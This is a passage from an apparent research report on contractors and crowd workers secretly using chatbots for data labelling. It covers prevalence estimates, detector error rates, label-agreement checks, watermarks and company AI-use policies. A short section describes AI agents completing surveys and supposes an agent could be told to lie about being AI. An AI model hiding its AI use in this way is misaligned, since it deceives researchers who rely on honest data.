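Two attention-check questions seemed more useful. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others said "round" or "circle". But 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. The differences in answers therefore partly reflect differences between the platforms' workers, and a researcher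 would need to test the questions within a single platform before relying on them.

Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, including the five people whose pasting looked suspicious. On Mechanical Turk, 39% of those who took the basic survey admitted it, but more than half of the people flagged for copying and pasting did not.

### How the estimates compare

Other work from the same summer supports a figure near 10% for written answers on Prolific. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) looked for participants who had pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers, then compared the recorded keys with the final text by hand. About 9% of 928 participants had submitted text they apparently had not typed, despite measures to discourage AI use. The keystrokes cannot show whether that text came from a chatbot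 or another person. In simulations, undetected cheating at this level shrank measured effects by 10% and raised the number of participants needed by up to 30%.

Estimates are higher when any copying or pasting counts as a sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin report that *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) found that up to 45% of participants in a Prolific study had copied or pasted text. That is an upper limit on AI use by pasting, since people also copy and paste for other reasons.

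The platforms looked more alike in 2023, when about a third of the summaries on Prolific and 33–46% of those on Mechanical Turk appeared to be AI-written. The 2025 gap may therefore depend on the task or on changes in who uses each platform. But Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, also found a gap when they asked workers about their AI use. Mechanical Turk workers reported using AI much more often than workers on Prolific or a third platform, Clickworker, and the answers did not change between two survey dates.

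### Matching chat histories to submitted work

All these studies infer AI use from its traces or rely on workers to report it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead looked at what workers had typed into ChatGPT. They obtained the chat histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

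The researchers compared timestamps and found that workers had sent ChatGPT a message during 12,564 submissions, or 1.76% of the total. They then used a language model to classify those exchanges, and it identified 7,100 submissions (1.00% of the total) in which ChatGPT had supplied any part of a requested answer. One of the researchers checked 100 of the 12,564 submissions and agreed with the model's classification of 88. Classification errors cannot explain why the figure is so low, because it could not have exceeded 1.76% even if every message sent during a submission had concerned the task.

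Missing data could make the estimate too low. About three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have, and any ChatGPT conversations that workers had deleted would probably be missing too. People who often cheat may also have been less willing to share their histories. On the other hand, regular ChatGPT users probably use it for Prolific work more than other workers do, which would make the estimate too high for the platform as a whole.

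An overall rate of 1% is compatible with much higher rates on particular tasks. For example, if 2% of submissions involve long written answers, and workers use AI for 30% of those but only 0.4% of everything else, the overall rate is about 1%. Rates measured on tasks that suit a chatbot, such as summarising or survey-writing, are therefore a poor guide to the average over all crowd work, and vice versa.

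Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it for 2% or more of theirs. The researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11.3% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study.

The rest of the survey used a list experiment, which lets people admit something without revealing their individual answers. Each person reports only how many statements on a list are true of them, and only some people's lists include the sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.20 without the statement and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it as true. The actual estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the estimate from direct answers.

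Both figures look too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it for a submission, the same share as among the observed workers, the figure for all surveyed workers would be at least 43%. The observed workers had averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, so they had many chances to use it, and people may forget a single use. The wording of the question could also affect the answers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in another survey, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI for written answers, after being promised that admitting it would not exclude them from future studies.

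Evidence on whether AI use has grown over time is mixed but not contradictory. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven surveys and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable rise during the following three years.

### Ratings and multiple-choice answers

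Ratings and choices, including preference labels, contain no text for a classifier to examine, and workers can enter them without pasting. Sehgal and colleagues provide the best evidence on such answers. Choices, ratings or exact answers appeared in 52.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, and free text in 57.5% (some had both). This shows that workers ask chatbots which option to pick, and a study that checks only written answers would miss much of this use.

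About 0.5% of all submissions contained an AI-supplied answer of this restricted kind. The rate for labelling tasks is unknown because the researchers did not count how many submissions required such answers. They also grouped evaluation and annotation with attitudes and personal experience, so they give no separate figure for the work closest to preference labelling.

Workers may also secretly use AI for only part of a task. Among the AI-assisted submissions, 40% involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. Xu and Malkin gave participants a multiple-choice comprehension question that three leading chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed it, compared with 91% of the other participants. The researchers suggest that some people use AI for the written answers and click carelessly through the rest. If so, workers who submit AI-written text may add random errors to the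 multiple-choice labels rather than a chatbot's consistent bias.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose checking multiple-choice labels by measuring how much workers agree with one another beyond what AI labels for the same items would explain. The method requires several workers per item and a good guess at which model they might use.

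How unevenly workers use AI may matter more to a developer than the average rate. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and without them the rate of such submissions would have been 0.4%. The same proportion of a team of 40, the size of OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, is about two people. A team that small might have no heavy AI users, or several who label a large share of the data.

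Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted work, almost exactly the same share as for unassisted work. They paid in all 60 cases where the instructions visible in the chat prohibited AI. A high approval rate therefore does not show that workers produced the answers themselves.

### Surveys completed by software alone

An AI agent can now complete a survey without a person reading it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should distinguish this from a person consulting a chatbot, and should not assume that an agent able to finish one survey could maintain a worker's account over many. They also argue that some published rates of AI assistance are too high because they come from studies that lacked routine quality controls. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it.

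Studies differ on how common automated survey respondents are. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected automation in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% elsewhere, and the automated responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than those of AI agents. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not let them test the detector.

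*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Even 6% is well above the 1% that Gordon and colleagues found on most platforms. The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the gap. Careless people at home, or people using a chatbot, might fail more often than participants who know a researcher is in the room.

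Instructions may work better on some agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents on their drone survey 270 times. Google's Gemini agent refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times when the survey included a request to answer without AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version 7 out of 30 times. The agents disclosed AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they finished. A determined user could probably instruct an agent to lie about this, but the researchers did not test that.

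### What researchers do with suspect answers

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen AI-written responses. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed such responses. Researchers worried about the problem were more likely to take part, so 44% is a poor estimate for the whole field.

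The usual signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. The field experiments give mixed support for using speed as a sign. In the summarising experiment, workers who admitted using AI spent 22% less time on the task. In the drone survey, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and other participants about six, although this difference was not statistically significant.

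Of the 44 researchers, who could choose more than one option, 25 excluded suspected AI answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analysed them separately, and six (13.6%) included them without special treatment. The 13.6% is a share of researchers, not of data, and each researcher may have found anything from one suspicious answer to hundreds. The answers may have reached models as well as academic papers, because 38 of the 100 experienced researchers had used crowdsourced text to train machine learning models.

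### From crowd workers to expert contractors

None of these studies examined the doctors, lawyers and programmers whom AI companies hire to write and rate answers. These contractors may be less likely than crowd workers to hand their work to AI, because someone with a well-paid job has more to lose than someone with a one-dollar task, and a company can select and monitor its contractors more closely than a survey researcher can. But Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, and among workers who used ChatGPT more. Expert labelling is long and well paid, and people who do it probably use chatbots often, so they may instead be more likely to use AI.

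Those are correlations among survey tasks, and a longer task also gives a worker more time to open a chatbot. A trial now under way, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), may show whether economic conditions cause AI use. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 Prolific participants, with comparison groups from other platforms, and to finish by the end of December 2026.

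## Tests of whether AI-made text and labels can be recognised

Developers who receive only the finished work, without keystroke records or chat histories, can run written answers through detection software or show them to human readers. They have to compare many labels at once to recognise AI-made ratings and choices.

### How detection software performs

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, because AI text tends to stay closer to the most likely wording. Others are classifiers, which learn from examples of human and AI text. Emi and Spero (2024) trained a commercial classifier, Pangram, on human texts paired with matching AI texts, and retrained it on human texts that it had wrongly flagged. Both kinds of detector give each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI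 text but also flags more human text.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on versions of them written by four AI models. One detector, Pangram, flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre as AI-written and missed at most 2% of the AI passages. An older open detector, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 31–78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

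These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested on. With a single threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with about 4% in its worst genre after tuning. Pangram still missed only about 2%. A developer without texts of known origin from its own task cannot tune the threshold this way.

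Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 at their default settings, on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a plain prompt. When the researchers disguised the AI text, the detectors missed 10–18% of it, and about a quarter or more of it in scientific writing. Determined users can defeat many of the signals detectors rely on, so a low error rate on ordinary chatbot text is weak evidence that a detector will catch people who are trying to avoid detection.

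### Short, edited and second-language text

A rater's explanation of a choice may be only a sentence or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyse. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram missed about 4% of passages under 50 words by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPTZero missed about 16%. Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flagged, reached 2.5% for short restaurant reviews. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that the accuracy of a newer version of Pangram depended heavily on length. The paper's own detectors caught more than 80% of AI-written mathematical proofs under 100 words.

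AI-edited text is even harder to detect. In the same paper, the best detector caught 59–76% of AI-edited passages in three tests, at a threshold that flags one human text in a thousand. Two well-known open detectors caught less than 3%. When AI had polished only a tenth of the sentences, the best detector caught 6%. Missing those passages may do little harm, because someone who writes an explanation and has a chatbot correct the grammar has still supplied the judgement. But a detector cannot distinguish this case from one where the person asked the chatbot for the judgement and then rewrote its answer.

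People who write in English as a second language may be falsely accused of using AI more often. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers and measured false positives on texts from before ChatGPT. The rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by native speakers raised the rate for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%, and lowered it for another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The writers and content were the same, so the detectors were responding to style.

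The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error comes from writing in a second language. It also didn't test Pangram or the other commercial detectors. Still, a developer with an international workforce can't assume that a false positive rate measured on American journalism will apply to its own contractors' writing.

### Why a good detector can accuse many innocent people

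Suppose a developer receives 10,000 written submissions, of which 1,000 are AI-made. Its detector correctly flags 90% of the AI-made submissions (900) and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones (450). If each submission came from a different worker, a third of the 1,350 flagged workers wrote their submissions themselves.

The share of flagged submissions that would be written by humans depends strongly on how common AI use is. The table shows how this share changes, with the detection rate kept at 90%.

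| AI-made share of all submissions | Detector flags 5% of human work | Detector flags 0.5% of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 35% |
| 10% | 33% | 5% |
| 40% | 8% | 1% |

The first row uses roughly the overall rate that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific. At that rate, most of the submissions flagged by a detector that sounds accurate would be honest work. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages, but that result is still statistically compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.6%, which would mean 54 wrongly flagged submissions out of 9,000.

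A developer can still use an imperfect detector to estimate how much of a dataset is AI-made. In the example, the detector flags 13.5% of all submissions, and the developer can correct this figure if it knows the two error rates:

AI-made share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate) = (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%

This is enough to decide whether to trust a batch of data, although it doesn't identify the people responsible.

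Several submissions from the same worker provide more evidence than one, but they also create more chances for error. At a 5% false positive rate, an honest worker who submits 100 texts would expect about five flags. Twenty flags would be very unlikely by chance if the errors were independent. They may not be, because if a worker's usual style triggers the detector, it will keep flagging that worker. The developer would need to compare the worker with honest people who write in a similar way.

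### Human readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to read articles of up to 1,000 words, half of them AI-written. Four readers who did not use chatbots for writing identified 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

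Five people who often used chatbots for writing did far better. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles, an AI article that they took for human writing. Of the detectors the researchers tested, only Pangram came close. Individually, the five caught 87% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones, rates close to those of the imaginary detector in the base-rate example. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a model released during the study, and none of the disguised ones. The majority vote still worked because the others made different mistakes.

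The five readers' vote did not mislabel any of the 150 human articles as AI-made, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. The researchers had looked for readers with the same background as an early participant who did very well, so the five are not typical of people who use chatbots. The articles were also much longer than most explanations of a rating.

For a company that reviews contractors' work, the results support choosing experienced reviewers and having several judge each text independently. They give less support to training ordinary reviewers with a list of warning signs. The five experts received no training or feedback, so the study doesn't show whether others could learn the skill. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide based on the experts' explanations, it caught only slightly more of the AI articles (76%, up from 71%), and its false positives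 also rose. Lists of suspicious words also go out of date. One expert who relied on such words, and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that tested Claude's writing.

Cost is another constraint. The readers earned $2 per article, so a five-person vote costs $10 per article, or $100,000 for 10,000 submissions. Sending them only the 1,350 submissions that the software flagged would cost $13,500. The readers shouldn't see the software's result, because their votes may then repeat it.

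### Why a click reveals so little

A preference label gives less evidence of who made it than a paragraph does, because a paragraph contains dozens of choices of wording and a label contains only one choice, which a careful person and a chatbot will often make the same way. Suppose a chatbot prefers answer A 90% of the time, people prefer it 75% of the time, and 10% of all labels are AI-made. If a label is A, the chance that it is AI-made rises from 10% to 12%. If it is B, the chance falls to 4%.

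The evidence gets stronger with more labels. If a worker copied the chatbot on 100 independent comparisons like this one, their choices would typically be over a thousand times more likely if they were copied than if an average person had made them. But an honest worker who is careful and well informed may agree with a good model much more often than other people do, and this test would treat that agreement as a sign of cheating.

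Developers commonly mix items with known answers into labelling tasks to catch workers who click at random. These items don't catch a worker who uses a chatbot that answers them correctly, and Xu and Malkin note that models arguably pass such checks more reliably than people. It would be more informative to use items that nearly all people label the same way and chatbots usually label differently, but developers would have to find new ones as models change.

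Unusual agreement among workers is another possible sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI-written answers, 14 cited high similarity between workers and 13 cited close resemblance to known model output. In labelling, however, agreement is also a sign of good work. Two workers who copy the same chatbot agree nearly all the time, so a quality check based on agreement would rank them above two honest workers.

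### Agreement that a model's labels cannot explain

The 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues for checking multiple-choice labels deals with this problem without any known answers. The developer has a model label the same items and sorts them by the model's label. Within each group, it then calculates

worker's score = agreement with a colleague on the same item − agreement with that colleague on different items

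Suppose that, among comparisons where the model prefers answer A, people prefer A in 70% and B in the rest, and a careful worker reports this preference correctly 90% of the time. Two careful workers then agree on the same item 82% of the time. Their labels for different items agree 55% of the time, only because both workers choose A more often than B. Each worker's score is the difference between these two rates, 0.27.

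A worker who copies the model will always answer A for items in this group. A careful colleague chooses A for 66% of the items, so the two agree 66% of the time whether or not they are labelling the same item, and the copier scores zero. The method therefore rewards workers for information that they share with other people and that the model's labels don't contain.

Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns a higher expected score than simple cheating, in which workers copy a model or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly. The proof requires honest workers' labels to have more in common with one another, after accounting for the developer's model, than AI labels have with human labels or other AI labels. In their data, this condition generally held when the developer and the cheaters used the same model, but often failed when they used different ones. The proof doesn't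 cover workers who form their own opinion and then combine it with a chatbot's answer.

The researchers tested the method on real labels from crowd workers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some guessed and others mostly gave the most common answer. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 50% is chance. On a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, the method averaged 85%, while the best of four alternatives reached 70%. In one of the less favourable mixtures of cheats, at the tenth percentile, the method reached 77%, while the alternatives fell below 50%. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, it was only one to two percentage points better than the best alternative.

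The 85% is probably optimistic, because the developer's labels also came from GPT-4. It could also be too low if some of the workers assumed to be honest had cheated. At 85%, a cheat would outrank an honest worker about 15% of the time, so the score alone doesn't justify dismissing people. A developer could better use it to choose whose work to check by hand. For developers who don't know which chatbot workers use, the researchers suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping the lowest.

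### Traces of watermarked text in a trained model

A model trained on AI-written answers may contain evidence of them. One possible source of this evidence is a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's provider adds to its text with a secret key. In one common scheme, the key and the preceding words determine a "green" quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the model chooses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Ordinary text contains about 25% green words, so 50 green words out of 100 would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

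Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a model trained on watermarked text learns a faint preference for the "green" words that the watermark favours. They call this property radioactivity. To test for it, someone with the watermark's key counts how many of the suspect model's word choices are green in contexts like those in the watermarked text. The preference is too weak to see in one answer, so the researchers counted hundreds of thousands of tokens. With 225,000 tokens, a green share of 25.5% instead of the 25% expected by chance would be more than five standard errors above chance. They counted each combination of words only once, because repeated phrases otherwise produced false alarms in models that had never seen watermarked text.

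Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers written by another Llama model, and varied the share that carried a watermark. "Full access" in the table means the tester can see the probabilities the suspect model assigns to each possible next word.

| What the tester has | Watermarked share of training text | Probability of so strong a trace by chance |
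|---|---|---|
| Full access and a record of the watermarked text | 1% | Below 1 in 10^30 |
| Only the model's answers and a record of the watermarked text | 1% | Below 1 in 10^10 |
| Full access but no record | 5% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Only the model's answers and no record | About 10% | Below 1 in 100,000 |

Further training on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks, including two versions of its own, also carried over to student models.

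The test works only if the original output had a watermark and the tester has the key, so it would miss most hidden substitution in older data. That may change, because EU rules have required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from that month carry the mark from the start. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company will offer a tool for checking text, but warns that detection works poorly on short, factual or lightly edited passages. The watermark also doesn't identify the user. Even a clear trace in a trained model would show only that watermarked text was in the training data, not which contractor supplied it.

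A bare choice between two answers contains no text to watermark, but a provider can watermark numerical scores. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge add or subtract 5 points out of 100 for harmless features of an answer, such as the style of quotation marks or the method used to solve a problem. Models trained on these scores picked up the judge's secret preferences without seeing any text by the judge. A test for the watermark detected all eight marked models and none of 40 unrelated ones.

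This is also evidence that a model can pick up a labelling model's preferences from its scores alone, at least when someone has planted those preferences deliberately. The method suits a company that wants to check whether a competitor has trained on its model's scores. It would be much less useful for catching a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, because the chatbot would have to mark its verdicts in ordinary conversations, and the contractor passes on only the choice.

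## Case reports from contractor work: bans, reviews, dismissals and monitoring

Companies that hire people to train chatbots generally forbid them to use AI for the work, and some dismiss those they catch. A September 2026 article by Cox for 404 Media describes these practices on OpenAI's projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors, who stayed anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. Two of them worked for the staffing firm Mercor.

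Some contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Others review that work, and part of a reviewer's job is to catch colleagues who have used AI. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many dashes) and work finished very quickly. One document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on a single clue. They may not use AI themselves, even to translate or to correct grammar with a program such as Grammarly. They also may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, which the document calls unreliable. They must not tell workers why they suspect AI use, since a worker who knows the signs can hide them.

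The best commercial detectors nearly always catch long, unedited AI text, so the dismissal of detectors is too sweeping. It makes more sense for a critique of two or three sentences. Pasting a critique into GPTZero would also send confidential material to another company. Judging the overall pattern is sound advice, as long as reviewers remember that an honest worker who naturally writes like a chatbot will look suspicious every time. Finding out how often reviewers are right would require testing them on work of known origin.

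The parts of this account do not all have equally good support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Reviewers may not use AI or AI detectors | An internal document; all three contractors confirmed the ban on AI |
| Mercor prohibits the use of language models to complete projects, and removes people when it confirms they have used one | Mercor's statement to 404 Media |
| Contractors have lost work for using AI | Two contractors, and a letter that one contractor presented as their dismissal |
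| AI use is widespread | Contractors' impressions |

The letter cited problems with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work, and the contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals. The ban and the removals are well supported because the company's statement and the workers' accounts agree.

It is hard to tell from these reports how many contractors use AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but in a group of 5,000, "tons" could mean 50 people (1%) or 500 (10%). A contractor also described Slack channels where colleagues post examples and ask whether they are AI-made, and said the answer is usually yes. But people post only work they already find suspicious, and the answer is a colleague's opinion.

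Even an exact count of dismissals would not show how many contractors use AI. Suppose two staffing firms each have 10,000 contractors and each dismisses 100 of them for using AI. If the first firm catches everyone who uses it, 1% of its contractors used AI. If the second catches only one in ten, 10% did. Both estimates would be lower if some of the dismissed contractors had not used AI.

### What the companies forbid

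Mercor's statement to 404 Media sounds stricter than the undated policy on its website. Under the policy, contractors may use ChatGPT to check their grammar and make small changes to phrasing and tone, as long as the ideas and structure are their own. They may not use a model to rate answers, justify ratings, or predict what code will do. The two positions are compatible if polishing a sentence does not count as using AI to complete a project. The policy may also be older than the statement, or individual clients may set stricter rules. A reviewer on the OpenAI project was not allowed to use even Grammarly.

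Handshake, which supplies expert labellers to AI laboratories, bans its contractors from using any AI tool that it has not authorised in writing, including tools that only correct grammar. Its *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* also requires them to keep their notes and drafts for at least 90 days after delivering the work, and Handshake can ask to see them.

Outlier, one of several labelling platforms run by Scale AI, tells workers in its *Community Guidelines* to complete tasks without help from other people, bots, scripts or third-party tools, unless an administrator requires them. Prolific permits AI only when the researcher running a study asks for it (*Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?*), and Mindrift, another supplier of training data, has a similar rule. Amazon Mechanical Turk prohibits answers from bots, scripts and other automated methods. It is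 less clear whether this covers a worker who enters a chatbot's answer by hand.

DataAnnotation is a subsidiary of the labelling company Surge AI, according to Futurism. DataAnnotation's *Frequently Asked Questions* contain no rule about workers' use of AI, although its contracts or project instructions may well contain one.

| Company | AI use by workers | Stated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Help with grammar and light rephrasing only | Flags work that is evidently AI-made; removes confirmed users |
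| Handshake | None without written authorisation | Suspends payment during a review; may reject the work and end the contract |
| Outlier | No third-party tools unless required | Removal from tasks, disabled account or other restrictions |
| Prolific | Only if the researcher asks for it | None given with the rule |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | No automated answers | Possible loss of the account and its balance |
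| DataAnnotation | No public rule in its FAQ | Possible loss of projects for poor or "problematic" work |

A contractor who moves between these companies could easily break a rule by accident. For example, Mercor's policy allows a Spanish-speaking chemist to have ChatGPT correct her English, but she could lose her pay for doing the same on a Handshake project.

A written ban may not change behaviour much by itself. In the summarising experiment on Prolific, asking workers not to use AI cut estimated use by only about an eighth. Companies that want compliance therefore have to check the work, monitor workers, or make honest work pay better.

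### Why developers that use AI labels still ban them for contractors

A developer that uses a model to label most of its data can still have good reasons to forbid its contractors from using one. For example, it may send contractors specifically the items that models get wrong. Mercor tells its contractors that many of the prompts they see are meant to deceive even the most advanced models.

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on items that a developer picked for their difficulty. Suppose a model judges 10,000 comparisons and gets 90% of them right. The developer sends people the 1,000 comparisons it considers hardest for the model, and these contain 600 of the model's 1,000 mistakes. If a contractor labels them by asking the same model, only 40% of the labels will be right.

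The developer also loses control over how the model does the labelling. Contractors may use different chatbots and prompts, so the developer cannot repeat the procedure or correct its bias. If the developer later discovers a fault in one chatbot, it won't know which labels to throw out.

At $5 per human preference label, which is within the range Lambert gives, 10,000 labels cost $50,000. If a tenth of them secretly come from a chatbot, the developer has paid $5,000 for labels it could have bought from a leading model for less than $10.

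Hidden substitution does more damage when the human labels are used to check a model. In the earlier example of a corrected estimate, 500 human labels showed that the model's rate was four points too low, which raised the estimate from 12% to 16%. If the people who labelled a quarter of that sample had copied the same model's answers, the human and AI labels would agree on that quarter, the average difference would shrink to about three points, and the estimate would fall to 15%.

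The standard error would also shrink, from about 1.1 points to 0.9, so the researcher would be more confident in a worse estimate. Copied labels would similarly mislead a developer that measures how often its labelling model agrees with people, because they make the model look more accurate than it is.

Contractors may also expose private information. Some of the real ChatGPT conversations that Cox describes come with a summary of what the user has previously asked for and where they may live. OpenAI removes usernames and runs the text through a filter for personal details, but acknowledges the filter can miss some. If a contractor pastes such a conversation into another company's chatbot, the user's details go to a company the user never dealt with. Outlier forbids workers to send any project material outside its systems, so pasting a task into a chatbot would break that rule as well as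 its rule on tools.

### Terms that restrict training on a chatbot's output

Hidden substitution can also breach the chatbot provider's terms. OpenAI restricts using its output to develop competing models. In 2025 Anthropic's consumer terms contained a similar restriction, and Google's general terms went further, listing the use of its AI-generated content to develop machine learning models as a form of abuse.

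If a contractor for one of OpenAI's competitors uses ChatGPT to write example answers, OpenAI's output ends up in the training data of a competing model. This breaks the clause on competing models in OpenAI's terms, which the contractor accepted. The competitor may not know that its dataset now contains text it could not have collected openly. If the project were for OpenAI itself, that clause would not apply, but the contractor would still have broken OpenAI's rule against presenting output as human-made.

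Such terms less clearly cover a bare choice between two answers. Providers may well think they do, since Anthropic's complaint about DeepSeek covered the use of Claude to grade answers against rubrics. Watermarks could make the problem worse for developers, because a model trained partly on text that contractors had secretly taken from Claude might show traces of Claude's watermark. Those traces would look the same as traces of deliberate distillation.

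### Pay, deadlines and unpaid time

AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the policy organisation TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 an hour.

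More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

The survey's organisers recruited participants through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. About four in five participants were employees, whereas the people in the OpenAI case were contractors. The survey is better evidence about ordinary raters than about experts, because its independent contractors earned a median of about $21 an hour, and DataAnnotation advertises rates that start at $20 for general work and $50 for licensed professionals in law, finance or medicine.

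Unpaid training can bring contractors' actual hourly pay below the advertised rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One interviewee, a British man starting a doctorate in literature, did about 36 hours of paid work for Outlier at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned about $11.25 an hour overall.

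Outlier's tasks also had timers. Workers who ran over could continue at a lower rate, but on some projects they earned nothing if they didn't finish within the extra time. An American teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch they had spent two hours on a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, couldn't identify the other before time ran out, and faced no pay for the task. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

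A timer changes what a worker gains by using a chatbot. Suppose a task pays $15 for one hour, but doing it properly takes 90 minutes and the last 30 are unpaid. An honest worker earns $10 an hour, while one who has a chatbot draft the explanation and finishes in half an hour earns $30 an hour. If an unfinished task pays nothing, the worker may need the chatbot to get paid at all.

This gives workers a motive, but it doesn't show that low pay causes hidden substitution. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance more often in the better-paid submissions on Prolific. Boredom may also matter. The contractor who showed Cox the dismissal letter said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work.

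### Workers under suspicion

Companies that withhold pay as soon as they suspect AI use shift the cost of their mistakes onto workers. If Handshake believes that someone has used a language model, it suspends all payment for that work while it investigates. Under its policy, the worker "may be given" a chance to provide evidence but is not guaranteed one. If Handshake decides against the worker, it pays nothing for the time spent on the work.

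The 90 days of drafts could help an honest writer, because rough versions are better evidence than a denial. They help less with ratings, which leave few drafts, and a dishonest worker can also ask a chatbot for rough notes. Under the rules for reviewers on the OpenAI project, a worker has even less to respond to. Someone who finished quickly because she had taught the subject for 20 years could easily explain her speed, but only if she knew it was the problem.

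How often companies punish innocent people is unknown. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that, after they had spent about three days comparing chatbot answers, Outlier suspended their account for breaching its policy. The worker had earned roughly $20–30, received none of it, and got no proper explanation. The suspension may have had nothing to do with AI use. Even when a company does accuse people of using AI, outsiders cannot tell how many of them did.

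### A contractor who chose the worst answers

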